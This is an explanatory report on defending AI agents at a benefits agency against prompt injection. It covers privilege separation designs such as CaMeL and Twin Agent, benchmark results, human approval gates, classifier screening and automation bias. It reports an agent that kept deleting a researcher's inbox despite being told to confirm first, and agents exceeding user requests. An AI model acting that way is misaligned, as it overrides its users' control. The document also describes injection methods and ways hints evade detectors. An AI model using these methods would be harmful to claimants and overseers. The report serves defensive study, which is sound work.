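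A privileged model can also write a program that lets untrusted text decide which actions to take. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without its policy checks and asked it to follow the instructions in a file, the privileged model wrote a loop that would carry out any tool command in the file. Two attacks succeeded as a result. An agency should therefore keep the policy checks on even when the model that writes the plan has read nothing hostile.

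### Six patterns and where they fit

CaMeL is one of a wider family of designs. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with current kinds of language model, so they recommend building each agent for a specific application.

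| Pattern | How it restricts the model | What an attacker can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | It picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | The choice of action, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan then execute | It fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted | The content of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted result | The result for the attacker's own document |
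| Dual LLM | The model with tools refers to untrusted text only by a variable name | The text behind the name |
| Code then execute | It writes a program, as in CaMeL, and software runs it | Values in the program, unless labels and policies protect them |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | The first step, such as a database query |

Map-reduce suits a document summariser well. The benefits agency would give each document to its own copy of the model, without tools, and a caseworker would read the results. A hidden instruction could then distort only the summary of the document that contains it. The caseworker's screen should show the summaries as plain text, since an image link in a summary could leak data as in EchoLeak. If the agency also wants an overview of several documents, it can use a method that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues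 suggest for comparing job applicants. A privileged model writes a template with blanks for details such as years of experience, and ordinary code fills them with values that quarantined models extracted from each CV separately.

A caseworker's assistant has to look things up and draft replies, so it needs more freedom. Plan-then-execute or code-then-execute would suit it, because its requests come from staff and the steps seldom depend on what a document says. For a similar assistant that handles email and calendars, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect most tasks to work as well as before. They also warn that an injection in an incoming email could make the assistant hide sensitive information in its reply using invisible characters. The agency could use software to strip such characters from every draft.

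An agent that changes records needs the most restrictive pattern. With an action selector, the model would only choose an action such as "change the address on the open claim", and ordinary software would take the new address from a form the claimant filled in after logging in. If the new value must come from a document, the agency needs code-then-execute with labels and policies. Setting the plan in advance would not be enough, because the plan would include the change and the attacker could supply the value.

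### Letting only narrow types of data across

In a strict two-model design, the privileged model never receives the contents of the documents, so it can't choose a next step that depends on them. For example, if a tenancy agreement shows that a claimant has moved in with a partner, the agency must ask about the partner's income, but a privileged model that receives only VAR1 has no basis for asking.

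*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the quarantined model may return only whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes or no, and choices from a list that the developers wrote in advance. None of these values can express a new instruction on its own, but a long list of numbers could encode text, so the software also limits how many values the model can return at once.

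For a tenancy agreement, the benefits agency might let the quarantined model return only the monthly rent, the number of adults in the home, and whether the landlord has signed. An attacker who fully controls that model can falsify all three answers but can't add an instruction such as "change the bank account". Names and addresses, which need free text, can still be passed in variables that the privileged model never reads.

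Jacob and colleagues tested this on three agents they built. A shopping agent received each customer review as two scores from 0 to 10, for how favourable and how relevant it was, and used the median scores to judge the product. A scheduling agent received a list of time slots instead of the other person's emails. Both worked about as well as their unprotected versions. A bug-fixing agent did noticeably worse, because the wording of a bug report often explains what is wrong and the permitted types could convey little more than where the fault might be. Choosing the right fields for this agent also took considerable testing.

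Much of a benefits claim is more like the meeting times than the bug reports, because entitlement rules depend largely on amounts, dates and yes-or-no conditions. A claimant's letter explaining why they missed an appointment is more like the bug reports, and a caseworker should probably read it.

### How much security costs in usefulness

Researchers often compare these designs on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated tasks that Alhindi used to test permissions. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues released it in *AgentDojo* (2024) with 97 tasks in four settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and online banking. Each security test pairs one task with one attacker's goal, and puts the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly have written it. The first version had 629 such pairs, and there are now more than 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt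 Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

Ordinary code checks the simulated accounts afterwards to see whether the agent did the task and whether the attacker reached the goal. The check uses ordinary code because a language model acting as judge might itself fall for the injection. Usefulness is the share of tasks the agent completes.

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, July 2026) describes a design meant to keep more of the usefulness. It has an Explore Agent that reads everything but cannot take privileged actions, and a Safe Agent that acts but does not read untrusted content. Before each step, the Explore Agent may send the Safe Agent a hint of at most 100 or 200 characters, depending on the task. The hint can be short because the Explore Agent sees what the Safe Agent has done so far and only has to supply what is missing. A detector also checks each hint for injected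 instructions.

The table gives results for the three designs. Only the AgentDojo rows are directly comparable, because Jacob and colleagues used their own tests. The two bug-fixing tests use different selections from the same public collection of bugs.

| Design and test | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, protected | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
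| CaMeL, AgentDojo | 61.9% | 30.9% | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| Twin Agent, AgentDojo | 61.9% | 62.9% | 41.5% | 0.1% |
| Twin Agent, bug fixing | 61.2% | 62.5% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| Type-directed, bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Type-directed, shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Type-directed, meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL's result comes from Hu and colleagues, who allowed it three attempts at each program instead of the usual ten to save computing costs. They report that the original CaMeL paper's figure was about 35%. Garby and colleagues found a similar rate on the banking tasks. CaMeL's policy checks blocked every attack, but it completed 37.5% of the tasks with the checks on and about twice as many with them off.

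CaMeL loses about half of its usefulness, but the loss depends heavily on the policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two policies on AgentDojo with the same model. The agent completed 33.2% of tasks under one policy and 62.5% under the other, and attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time under both. Some of the loss is unavoidable because AgentDojo includes tasks that no safe policy would allow and a benefits agency would not want, such as doing whatever a file says.

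Label checks can save work for an agency that would otherwise have staff approve the agent's actions. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), a basic agent completed 24.3% of tasks without human intervention. Agents that needed approval only for tool calls that failed a label check completed between 35.5% and 59.1%, and the share was highest for an agent that planned its steps to avoid such failures.

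Twin Agent avoids the loss on average, but not on every set of tasks. It completed 66.7% of the Slack tasks, compared with 90.5% for the unprotected agent, and made up the difference on other tasks. It also cost about twice as much to run in the bug-fixing test.

Unlike CaMeL, Twin Agent relies on attackers being unable to fit a working injection into a short hint. Hu and colleagues tested this on bug fixing with an attack designed for Twin Agent. They used an automated search to find persuasive hints of up to 100 characters, then planted text telling the Explore Agent to copy one of them, which it did every time. The detector missed at least one malicious hint in 57 of 232 runs, and in 11 runs (4.7%) the Safe Agent carried out the attacker's action. When they repeated those 11 runs five times each, the attack never worked again. They attribute the successes to chance, but a fraudster who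 can send many documents needs only one attack to succeed.

At the benefits agency, a 200-character hint could still contain "The claimant has confirmed the new account" and an account number. The length limit is a deterministic safeguard, but the Safe Agent's use of the hint is not deterministic. Twin Agent might suit work where a rare failure is tolerable, such as sorting incoming documents. For payments, the agency would do better to accept CaMeL's restrictions, or use narrow data types, and leave the remaining cases to staff.

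### The OpenClaw study

A simpler separation also helps a great deal. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested one in March 2026 on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for AI agents. Both work for the security company Trend Micro. They took 22,899 different attacks that had succeeded in an earlier Microsoft competition, all of which tried to make an email assistant send an unauthorised message. A single agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 mini resisted all but 649 of them. Cheng and Tsao then tried those 649 against three defences:

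| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, out of 649 |
|---|---|
| One agent that first puts each email into a fixed format with fields such as sender, subject and summary | 92 (14.18%) |
| Two agents, one that reads email and one that can send it | 2 (0.31%) |
| Two agents and the fixed format | 0 |

Cheng and Tsao report a 323-fold improvement from isolation alone, which cut successful attacks from 649 to two. This figure somewhat overstates the defence's effect, because they chose the 649 attacks for having worked once against the single agent. Language models vary from run to run, so some of those attacks would have failed a second time without any defence. If only half would have worked again, the improvement would be about 160-fold. That is still large, and isolation required no change to the model.

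However, the injected content often reached the agent that could send email. In the version with both defences, it survived in 63.7% of the summaries that the reading agent passed on. Cheng and Tsao had set a filter to record suspicious phrases but not block them. Still, none of the attacks worked, apparently because summarising removed the instructions' persuasive wording. This protection therefore depends partly on how the email agent responds to the summary. A strict two-model design would avoid that dependence by never showing the summary to the model that acts.

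Cheng and Tsao did not test adaptive attacks, so the zero result applies only to attacks written against a different system. An attacker who knew about the two agents would write an instruction meant to survive summarising, perhaps as an "action item", since the format has a field for those.

### Hijacked actions and falsified data

All these designs aim to stop an attacker from hijacking the agent's actions, such as by using a payslip to make it change a stranger's bank account. None of them can detect false information in a payslip. The false income of $400 passed through CaMeL without breaking any rule, and it would also pass through a type-directed design because it is a number. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent misinformation.

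An attacker may be able to sway a model's decision with content that contains no command, which *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls "judgment manipulation". For example, a claimant might add several official-sounding paragraphs praising the quality of their evidence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that separating instructions from data is unlikely to be enough, since hostile data can do damage through the values passed to a tool.

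The few attacks that beat the strongest designs changed content that the user had asked the agent to act on. The system that Garby and colleagues built failed in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the agent did so after the attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. Garby and colleagues note that several independently built systems fail on much the same cases, which they take as a limit of the whole approach.

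An attacker can also use falsified data to steer an agent without changing its plan. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, which an agency might want for an old system that agents can't access any other way. The privileged model can't see the screen, so it has to write a plan with many branches. One branch might be to close a cookie notice if one appears. An attacker can put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, so that the agent follows that branch, clicks on the notice and lands on the attacker's website.

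Separation limits how far a falsehood can spread. Suppose the agency's rules reduce an award by 50 cents for each dollar of income. Reporting a monthly income of $400 instead of $1,400 would then gain the claimant $500 a month. That loss affects one claim, whereas a hijacked agent with broad access could redirect payments on thousands. The limit holds only if the quarantined model reads each claim separately. If the agency puts fifty payslips into one prompt to save money, an instruction in one can change the figures for the other forty-nine.

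A forged payslip would produce the same $500 without any knowledge of AI, and this type of fraud existed before the agent did. A hidden instruction leaves the $1,400 visible on the payslip, so a caseworker who compares the payslip with the draft will see that the numbers differ. A forged payslip agrees with the draft, and only an outside source, such as the tax authority's payroll records, can expose it. CaMeL's labels help because they show which figures come only from a claimant's own documents. The policy could hold back any award that depends on such a figure until software has matched it with the payroll records.

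Sometimes the false statement hurts the claimant. A landlord who wants a family out could write that they have already left, and the agent might draft a decision to stop their housing support. The letter contains no command and comes from someone the agency would normally expect to hear from. The agency has to ask the family before stopping the payment.

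## Requiring a person's approval before an AI agent acts

Permissions and separation can't stop a landlord's false letter, but the agency can still prevent the harm by requiring a person's approval before the AI agent stops the family's payment.

The approval requirement has to be enforced outside the model, like other safeguards against a hijacked agent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and did not stop when told to.

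### How the gate works

Sharma and Shah treat whatever the model generates as a proposal, which ordinary software must check before anything happens. At the benefits agency, a change of bank account might go through these steps:

1. The model generates a call to the payment system. Software between the two intercepts the call and checks that every field is valid.
2. The software looks up the action in a register of tools, which records what each tool can change and whether it needs approval. If the software can't classify the action, it refuses the call.
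3. If the action needs approval, the software stores the call and puts a request on a caseworker's screen.
4. The caseworker permits or refuses the change under their own login, which the agent cannot use.
5. The software carries out the stored call exactly as the caseworker saw it. If any detail has changed in the meantime, the caseworker has to approve it again.

The agency's designers write the register, and the agent can't alter it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when an action needs approval. Otherwise a hijacked agent could classify the attacker's payment as routine. The Directorate and its partners also advise holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, since the logs may be the only record of an attack.

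### Which actions wait

The same guidance recommends classing actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a framework for agents that operate a computer through its screen, applies this to particular kinds of action. It accepts logging and a later check for low-risk navigation, but generally calls for a preview or explicit approval for high-impact actions. It also favours reversible versions of an action, such as saving a draft instead of sending a message.

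The benefits agency might use three classes:

| Class | Actions (illustrative) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Read the open claim, extract figures from a payslip, save a draft decision | Nothing leaves the agency, and staff can delete a draft |
| Proceed with later audit | Ask the claimant for a missing document using a fixed template, move a claim to another team's queue | A mistake is a nuisance that staff can correct, so they check a random sample each week |
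| Wait for approval | Change a bank account, stop or reduce a benefit, send personal data to a third party, delete a record | The harm is serious or hard to undo |

Designers have to judge reversibility by effects outside the database. A letter that gives a woman's new address to her former partner is a small action in monetary terms, but nobody can undo it.

How often the agent repeats an action matters too. One unnecessary request for a payslip is a nuisance, but five thousand in an afternoon would overwhelm the agency's phone lines. The register can therefore move an action into a stricter class once the agent has taken it a certain number of times.

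### What the approver has to see

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an approval request that looks harmless. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice data into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains the data the user wanted to keep private.

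An approver at the benefits agency would need to see three things before approving a change to a bank account. The first is the exact action, which the software copies from the stored call: the claim, the old and new account numbers, and the amount and date of the next payment. The second is the original evidence, which here is the scanned letter rather than the agent's transcription of it. The third is which details came from untrusted content. The screen should mark these, and CaMeL's labels already identify them.

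A caseworker cannot rely on the agent's own summary when deciding whether to approve an action. An attacker who controls the model chooses the explanation as well as the action, and can make the agent report that the claimant telephoned to confirm a change. An uncompromised agent would write the same sentence after a real call, so the caseworker cannot tell the two cases apart by reading it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users reported, recommends evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots or short video replays.

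Hossain and colleagues tested how much the display matters. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 proposed actions each, half of which broke the user's stated restrictions. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the approver saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
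| Also the user's restrictions and a full log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last display quotes the user's restriction, then shows what the action would do given the earlier steps. For report.csv, it shows that the file came from raw invoice data and would go to the auditor. A separate recorder supplies these facts without relying on the agent's account of its actions.

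Most of the improvement came from simply showing people the evidence. Whether organising it helped further is uncertain, because the estimated effect ranges from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, each of the two fuller displays failed in 7 of 30 cases. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of unsafe actions. Half of the actions these volunteers saw were unsafe, whereas a caseworker might see one unsafe action a month.

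Attackers can also manipulate approval requests, so the agency has to control how the request screen is built and what appears on it.

### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many requests stop paying close attention to them, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) and others call approval fatigue. The best measurements come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the figure was 97% by August 2026.

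A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most requests are probably safe. But the same users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they do object when they have something substantial to judge. An Anthropic experiment measured attention more directly. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

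The testers were working in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them, so caseworkers handling real claims may do better. Low stakes do not explain the decline within a session as easily, because the stakes were just as low at the start. Anthropic was also comparing the testers with a product it sells.

In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner said they paid less attention as approval requests became familiar, and another said they often approved them without much thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative,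 typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files.

Studies of agents that operate a web browser suggest that people have trouble intervening even when they are watching. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants use four kinds of oversight on live websites. The kind of oversight more reliably affected how often participants encountered a problematic action than whether they could correct it once it was visible. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but participants were not correspondingly better at stopping the rest. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent fell for manipulative web designs less often in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. They also focused on the agent's chosen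 path, so they noticed less of the rest of the page.

### Fewer and better-placed gates

The simplest remedy is to ask for approval less often. If the benefits agency required approval for one action in each of its 10,000 weekly cases, and each approval took 33 seconds, staff would spend about 92 hours a week on them. If only the 200 or so weekly changes of account needed approval, staff could read all the requests in under two hours at that pace, so they would have time to spend several minutes on each.

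Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out where to place checks in a long task. Frequent checks interrupt the user, but a late check may mean redoing many steps after an early mistake. Their model places checks to minimise the total expected time. In a test with 48 participants, tasks took 13.54% less time with these intermediate checks than with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The agents in this study made ordinary mistakes and were not under attack. An agency can use the method to save time on long tasks, but has to require approval before an irreversible action even where the model would not place a check.

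Asking people for approval less often doesn't by itself make them more careful. In the experiment that compared user-written rules with individual approvals, participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The rules cut the number of requests from 18 to 10.9 on average, but they decided little in advance, because 114 of the 140 rules told the agent to ask each time. When the agent did ask, participants with rules approved 67% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% for those without. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups didn't see exactly the same requests, but it doesn't support the idea that people pay closer attention when they get fewer requests.

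Requiring approval seems to help more when the approver can easily check the request. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had already compromised. Only 8.6% noticed a problem when the screen carried a fixed notice about risks, compared with 20% when it showed constant reminders and 25% when alerts interrupted the work. These alerts raised the rate from 6.3% to 40% in a task with cover letters, which are quick to check, but only from 9.3% to 15% in an email task that required more checking. The agency could make checking easier by showing the old and new account numbers next to the scanned letter, so that the caseworker doesn't have to search for them.

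### Delays, second approvers and separate channels

The experiments above all tested one person making decisions at a screen, so the case for the remedies below rests more on reasoning than on trials with AI agents.

A delay gives someone time to notice an attack before the harm becomes permanent. The agency could hold each change of account for two working days, keep paying into the old account, and notify the claimant at the contact details it already had. A delay without a notice achieves little, because nobody has a reason to check the change. A delay can also harm claimants, such as someone who has left an abusive partner and needs the next payment to go somewhere other than their joint account. The agency therefore needs a way for a senior caseworker to approve urgent changes without the delay.

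For the most serious actions, the agency can require two people to approve. Changkun, a software blogger, writes that the industry sometimes requires several people to approve high-risk actions. If each approver independently misses an attack with probability m, both miss it with probability m². With the best display in Hossain and colleagues' study, m was 24.2%, so two approvers would both miss about 6% of attacks. With the tired testers in Anthropic's experiment, m was 86.4%, so two of them would both miss about 75%. A second approver therefore helps much more when the first is already attentive.

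Even these figures are optimistic, because two people looking at the same misleading screen tend to make the same mistake. Each may also assume the other has checked. The agency could reduce both problems by giving them different tasks. For example, one caseworker might compare the letter with the claim while the other contacts the claimant, and neither would see the other's decision before making their own.

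The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that several agents approve moderate-risk actions, and that a person also approve high-risk ones. Agreement between agents that run on the same model is weaker evidence than it appears, because an attack that works on one will often work on the others.

Confirming a request through a separate channel gives the approver information that they cannot get from the screen. Before changing a bank account, a caseworker telephones the claimant on a number that was on file before the request arrived. If a letter asks the agency to change both the telephone number and the account, the caseworker calls the old number. An attacker who forged the letter would then also have to control the claimant's phone. The agent must not make the call or record the answer, because a hijacked agent could report a confirmation that never happened.

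At ten minutes per call, 200 changes a week would take about 33 hours, or most of one person's working week. That is a significant amount of staff time, but its cost is small compared with the losses from diverted payments calculated earlier. A call also works for the landlord's letter, because the caseworker can ask the family whether they have moved out. Claimants who have no phone or whose number is out of date may need to visit an office or wait for a letter instead. Calling also fails if the thief is a relative who answers the claimant's phone.

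### Automated pre-screening

An agency can have software examine each request and pass only the suspicious ones to a person. Claude Code's auto mode does this with a language model as a classifier. A fast filter checks each action and tends to block when in doubt. The classifier then examines the blocked actions more carefully and releases those it judges safe. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, the fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%.

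The classifier stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that a person had approved, while the testers stopped 13.6%. The testers stopped only six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so people and the classifier apparently tended to miss the same ones. Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the share stopped to just 89.6%.

In a test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs compared how coding agents withstood prompt injection with and without automatic screening of their actions. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access and 5.83% when OpenAI's automatic reviewer checked its actions. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but the average rate for Anthropic's latest models was 0.09% without it, so auto mode had little room to reduce it. OpenAI has since released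 a new version of its reviewer.

A language model that screens an agent's actions can be fooled by the same text that fooled the agent. Anthropic reduces this risk by giving the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's actions. It withholds the documents the agent read, where an injection would be, and the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to a wrong decision. Including them made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request.

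With this protection, a classifier at the benefits agency can't tell whether an account number came from the claimant's logged-in session or from a stranger's letter, because it doesn't see the documents. Anthropic's classifier also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone too far, usually because it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. Anthropic wrote that for someone who already reviews every action carefully, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression".

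Screening can work without a language model. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which files an agent made from which data and compares each action with the user's restrictions. When the monitor could block actions, the number of attacks that caused unauthorised effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with one agent, and from 58 to 7 with another. Each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. An attacker can't persuade the monitor to allow an action, but the monitor depends on complete records. In a separate test on violations spread over several steps, it detected 86% with full records and 64% when some were missing. Detection fell to 75% against a fixed set of attacks adapted to the monitor.

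*CURA* (2026) describes an alarm for computer-use agents that also works from recorded activity. It sets the alarm's threshold to limit false alarms, which take up an approver's attention just as unnecessary approval requests do.

Screening doesn't necessarily make people more careful with the actions it passes on. In the experiment with the simulated day, another group used a model that approved eight harmless actions itself and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants approved 46% of those seven, slightly more than the 40% among people who had to decide on all 18 actions.

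The benefits agency should therefore let the screen add requests to a caseworker's queue but never exempt a request that requires approval. If a claimant's letter asks for a new account, the change must wait for a caseworker, however safe it looks to the screen. The screen can also hold back a routine request for a missing document if the agent has suddenly addressed it to someone other than the claimant. Anthropic similarly recommends that people using its product still review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

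## How well officials catch wrong AI outputs

Many government AI systems only produce a score, a match or a recommendation, and an official decides what to do about it. If an attacker has corrupted the output, the harm depends on whether the official notices. At the benefits agency, a hidden instruction in a payslip might make the agent recommend an award that the claimant isn't entitled to, and the caseworker who reads the recommendation may be the last person able to stop the payment.

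### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system and check its output too little. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two resulting errors: errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which they do nothing because the system raised no alert. An attacker who plants a false recommendation depends on an error of commission, while one who keeps a fraudulent claim's risk score low depends on an error of omission. Errors of omission are probably harder to prevent in such cases because the official may never open the file.

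Selective adherence means accepting advice when it fits what one already believes and discounting it otherwise. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three Dutch experiments to test for this and for a tendency to trust algorithms more than people. They gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher, and said it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. The 605 participants in the first experiment followed the algorithm no more than the expert, but this doesn't mean that they caught the bad predictions. The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of low performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

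The third experiment is the most relevant to government because its 1,345 participants were civil servants. They showed neither tendency. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and they suspect the scandal made civil servants more alert. If so, an agency can't count on the same alertness in ordinary times.

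The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested people who make similar decisions for a living, but in companies rather than government. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment. In it, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. They earned more if the applicants they chose did better at arithmetic or repaid more money. About a third decided alone, a third had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had.

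The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Those who decided without AI favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory AI participants discriminated against women. But they did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore report algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good, rather than automation bias.

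These professionals often disagreed with the AI, but not selectively. A reviewer who rejects good and bad advice at the same rate lets through the same share of corrupted outputs as of sound ones. How often officials overrule a system therefore shows little about whether they would catch a corrupted output. The experiment had no attacker, and participants knew about the AI's bias. A real attack would be rare and hidden, so it should be harder to notice.

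### Green's critique of human oversight

Green, a critic of government algorithms, reviewed 41 policy documents that call for human oversight. Twenty, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, restrict solely automated decisions. Fourteen stress that officials may overrule the system, and seven require human input to be "meaningful".

Green argues that nearly all policies requiring officials to review algorithms' outputs rely on them to judge when an algorithm is wrong, which people can't do reliably. The review therefore removes few errors, but it reassures the public, so agencies can adopt systems that would otherwise look too flawed to use. When a system does harm, the blame falls on the official who reviewed the output, although managers and suppliers chose and designed the system.

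Police officers in London judged a face recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a wrong face recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", despite having acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Judges in several parts of the US make the opposite mistake. They often overrule a risk score's recommendation to release a defendant, which typically makes the decision worse.

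The usual remedies have also had limited success. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Green sees a deeper problem in the job itself, because an agency buys a system that predicts better than its staff do, then asks the same staff to find the system's mistakes, which is harder than making the predictions.

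That last point applies less to attacks than to ordinary errors. A caseworker can catch the false income of $400 by reading the payslip, without having to predict anything better than the model does. Green's argument is strongest when an official has only the prediction to go on, as with a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend.

### When oversight has worked

The main counterexample comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate. Software shows them a score for the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined decisions staff made when some of the scores were wrong. They were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, and Green acknowledges that they overrode many of the errors.

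One likely reason is that the staff knew things the score did not reflect. They had heard the caller's allegation and could look up the family's history, so a low score on an alarming call stood out. They could also override the score, though sometimes only with a supervisor's approval. The same paper cites earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased people's reliance on automated advice, and having to answer to others for a decision reduced it.

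Defenders of oversight can therefore argue that it works when reviewers have independent evidence, enough time and real authority. The Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests that authority alone does little. Participants were free to overrule the AI, but they saw only the applicant details that the AI also used and couldn't find out more. In interviews afterwards, some complained that they never learned how their decisions had turned out, so they couldn't learn when to distrust the advice. Independent evidence is the most plausible explanation for the different results in the two cases, although two cases with such different tasks can't prove it.

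Green and the defenders both want evidence that oversight works. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues that the law should require this evidence because oversight works in some settings and fails in others. Green wants agencies, before adopting a system, to test whether people can oversee it, first in experiments with the public and then with the staff who will use it. Green would go further and make agencies publish the results and win approval from the public or an elected body. The benefits agency would then have to show that its caseworkers catch false recommendations, not just that a caseworker signs every decision.

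### One passport photograph, two faces

Face morphing shows what happens when an attack fools the software and the official together. A morph is a photograph that blends two people's faces. The attack works as follows:

1. A wanted man finds an accomplice of similar age and appearance who has a clean record, and blends their photographs with a free app.
2. The accomplice applies for a passport with the blended picture. It resembles the accomplice, so the passport office accepts it.
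3. The office issues a genuine passport in the accomplice's name, which will pass every check for forgery.
4. The wanted man presents the passport at a border. The gate compares his face with the photograph, finds them similar enough and lets him through. An officer who looked at the two would probably do the same.

In 2018 German activists got a photomontage, or morph, into a passport. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites this as one of several cases. Nobody knows how common morphs are. According to the guidance, the known cases came to light through traditional border and immigration work.

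People are bad at comparing strangers' faces, even when neither photo has been morphed. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research showing that people are often right only 70% to 80% of the time. In one study, passport officers did no better than untrained people. In a German study they did better, but officers who had been in the job longer did worse than their newer colleagues. Specialist face examiners are reliably much better than either group. Modern matching software often outperforms all of them on good images, and the system used in the 2024 paper made no errors on 160 pairs of faces.

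Skill at comparing faces helps much less with morphs, which are images that blend two people's faces. The survey *Face Morphing Attack Generation & Detection* (2020) concludes that both skilled and unskilled observers "drastically fail" to detect them. *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (2022) tested people on 400 photographs from automated border gates, paired with suspect images, and on 180 morphs shown without a comparison photograph. Experienced observers missed many morphs, and people were less accurate overall than four detection programs. Accurate face-matching software doesn't help by itself, because a good morph resembles both people.

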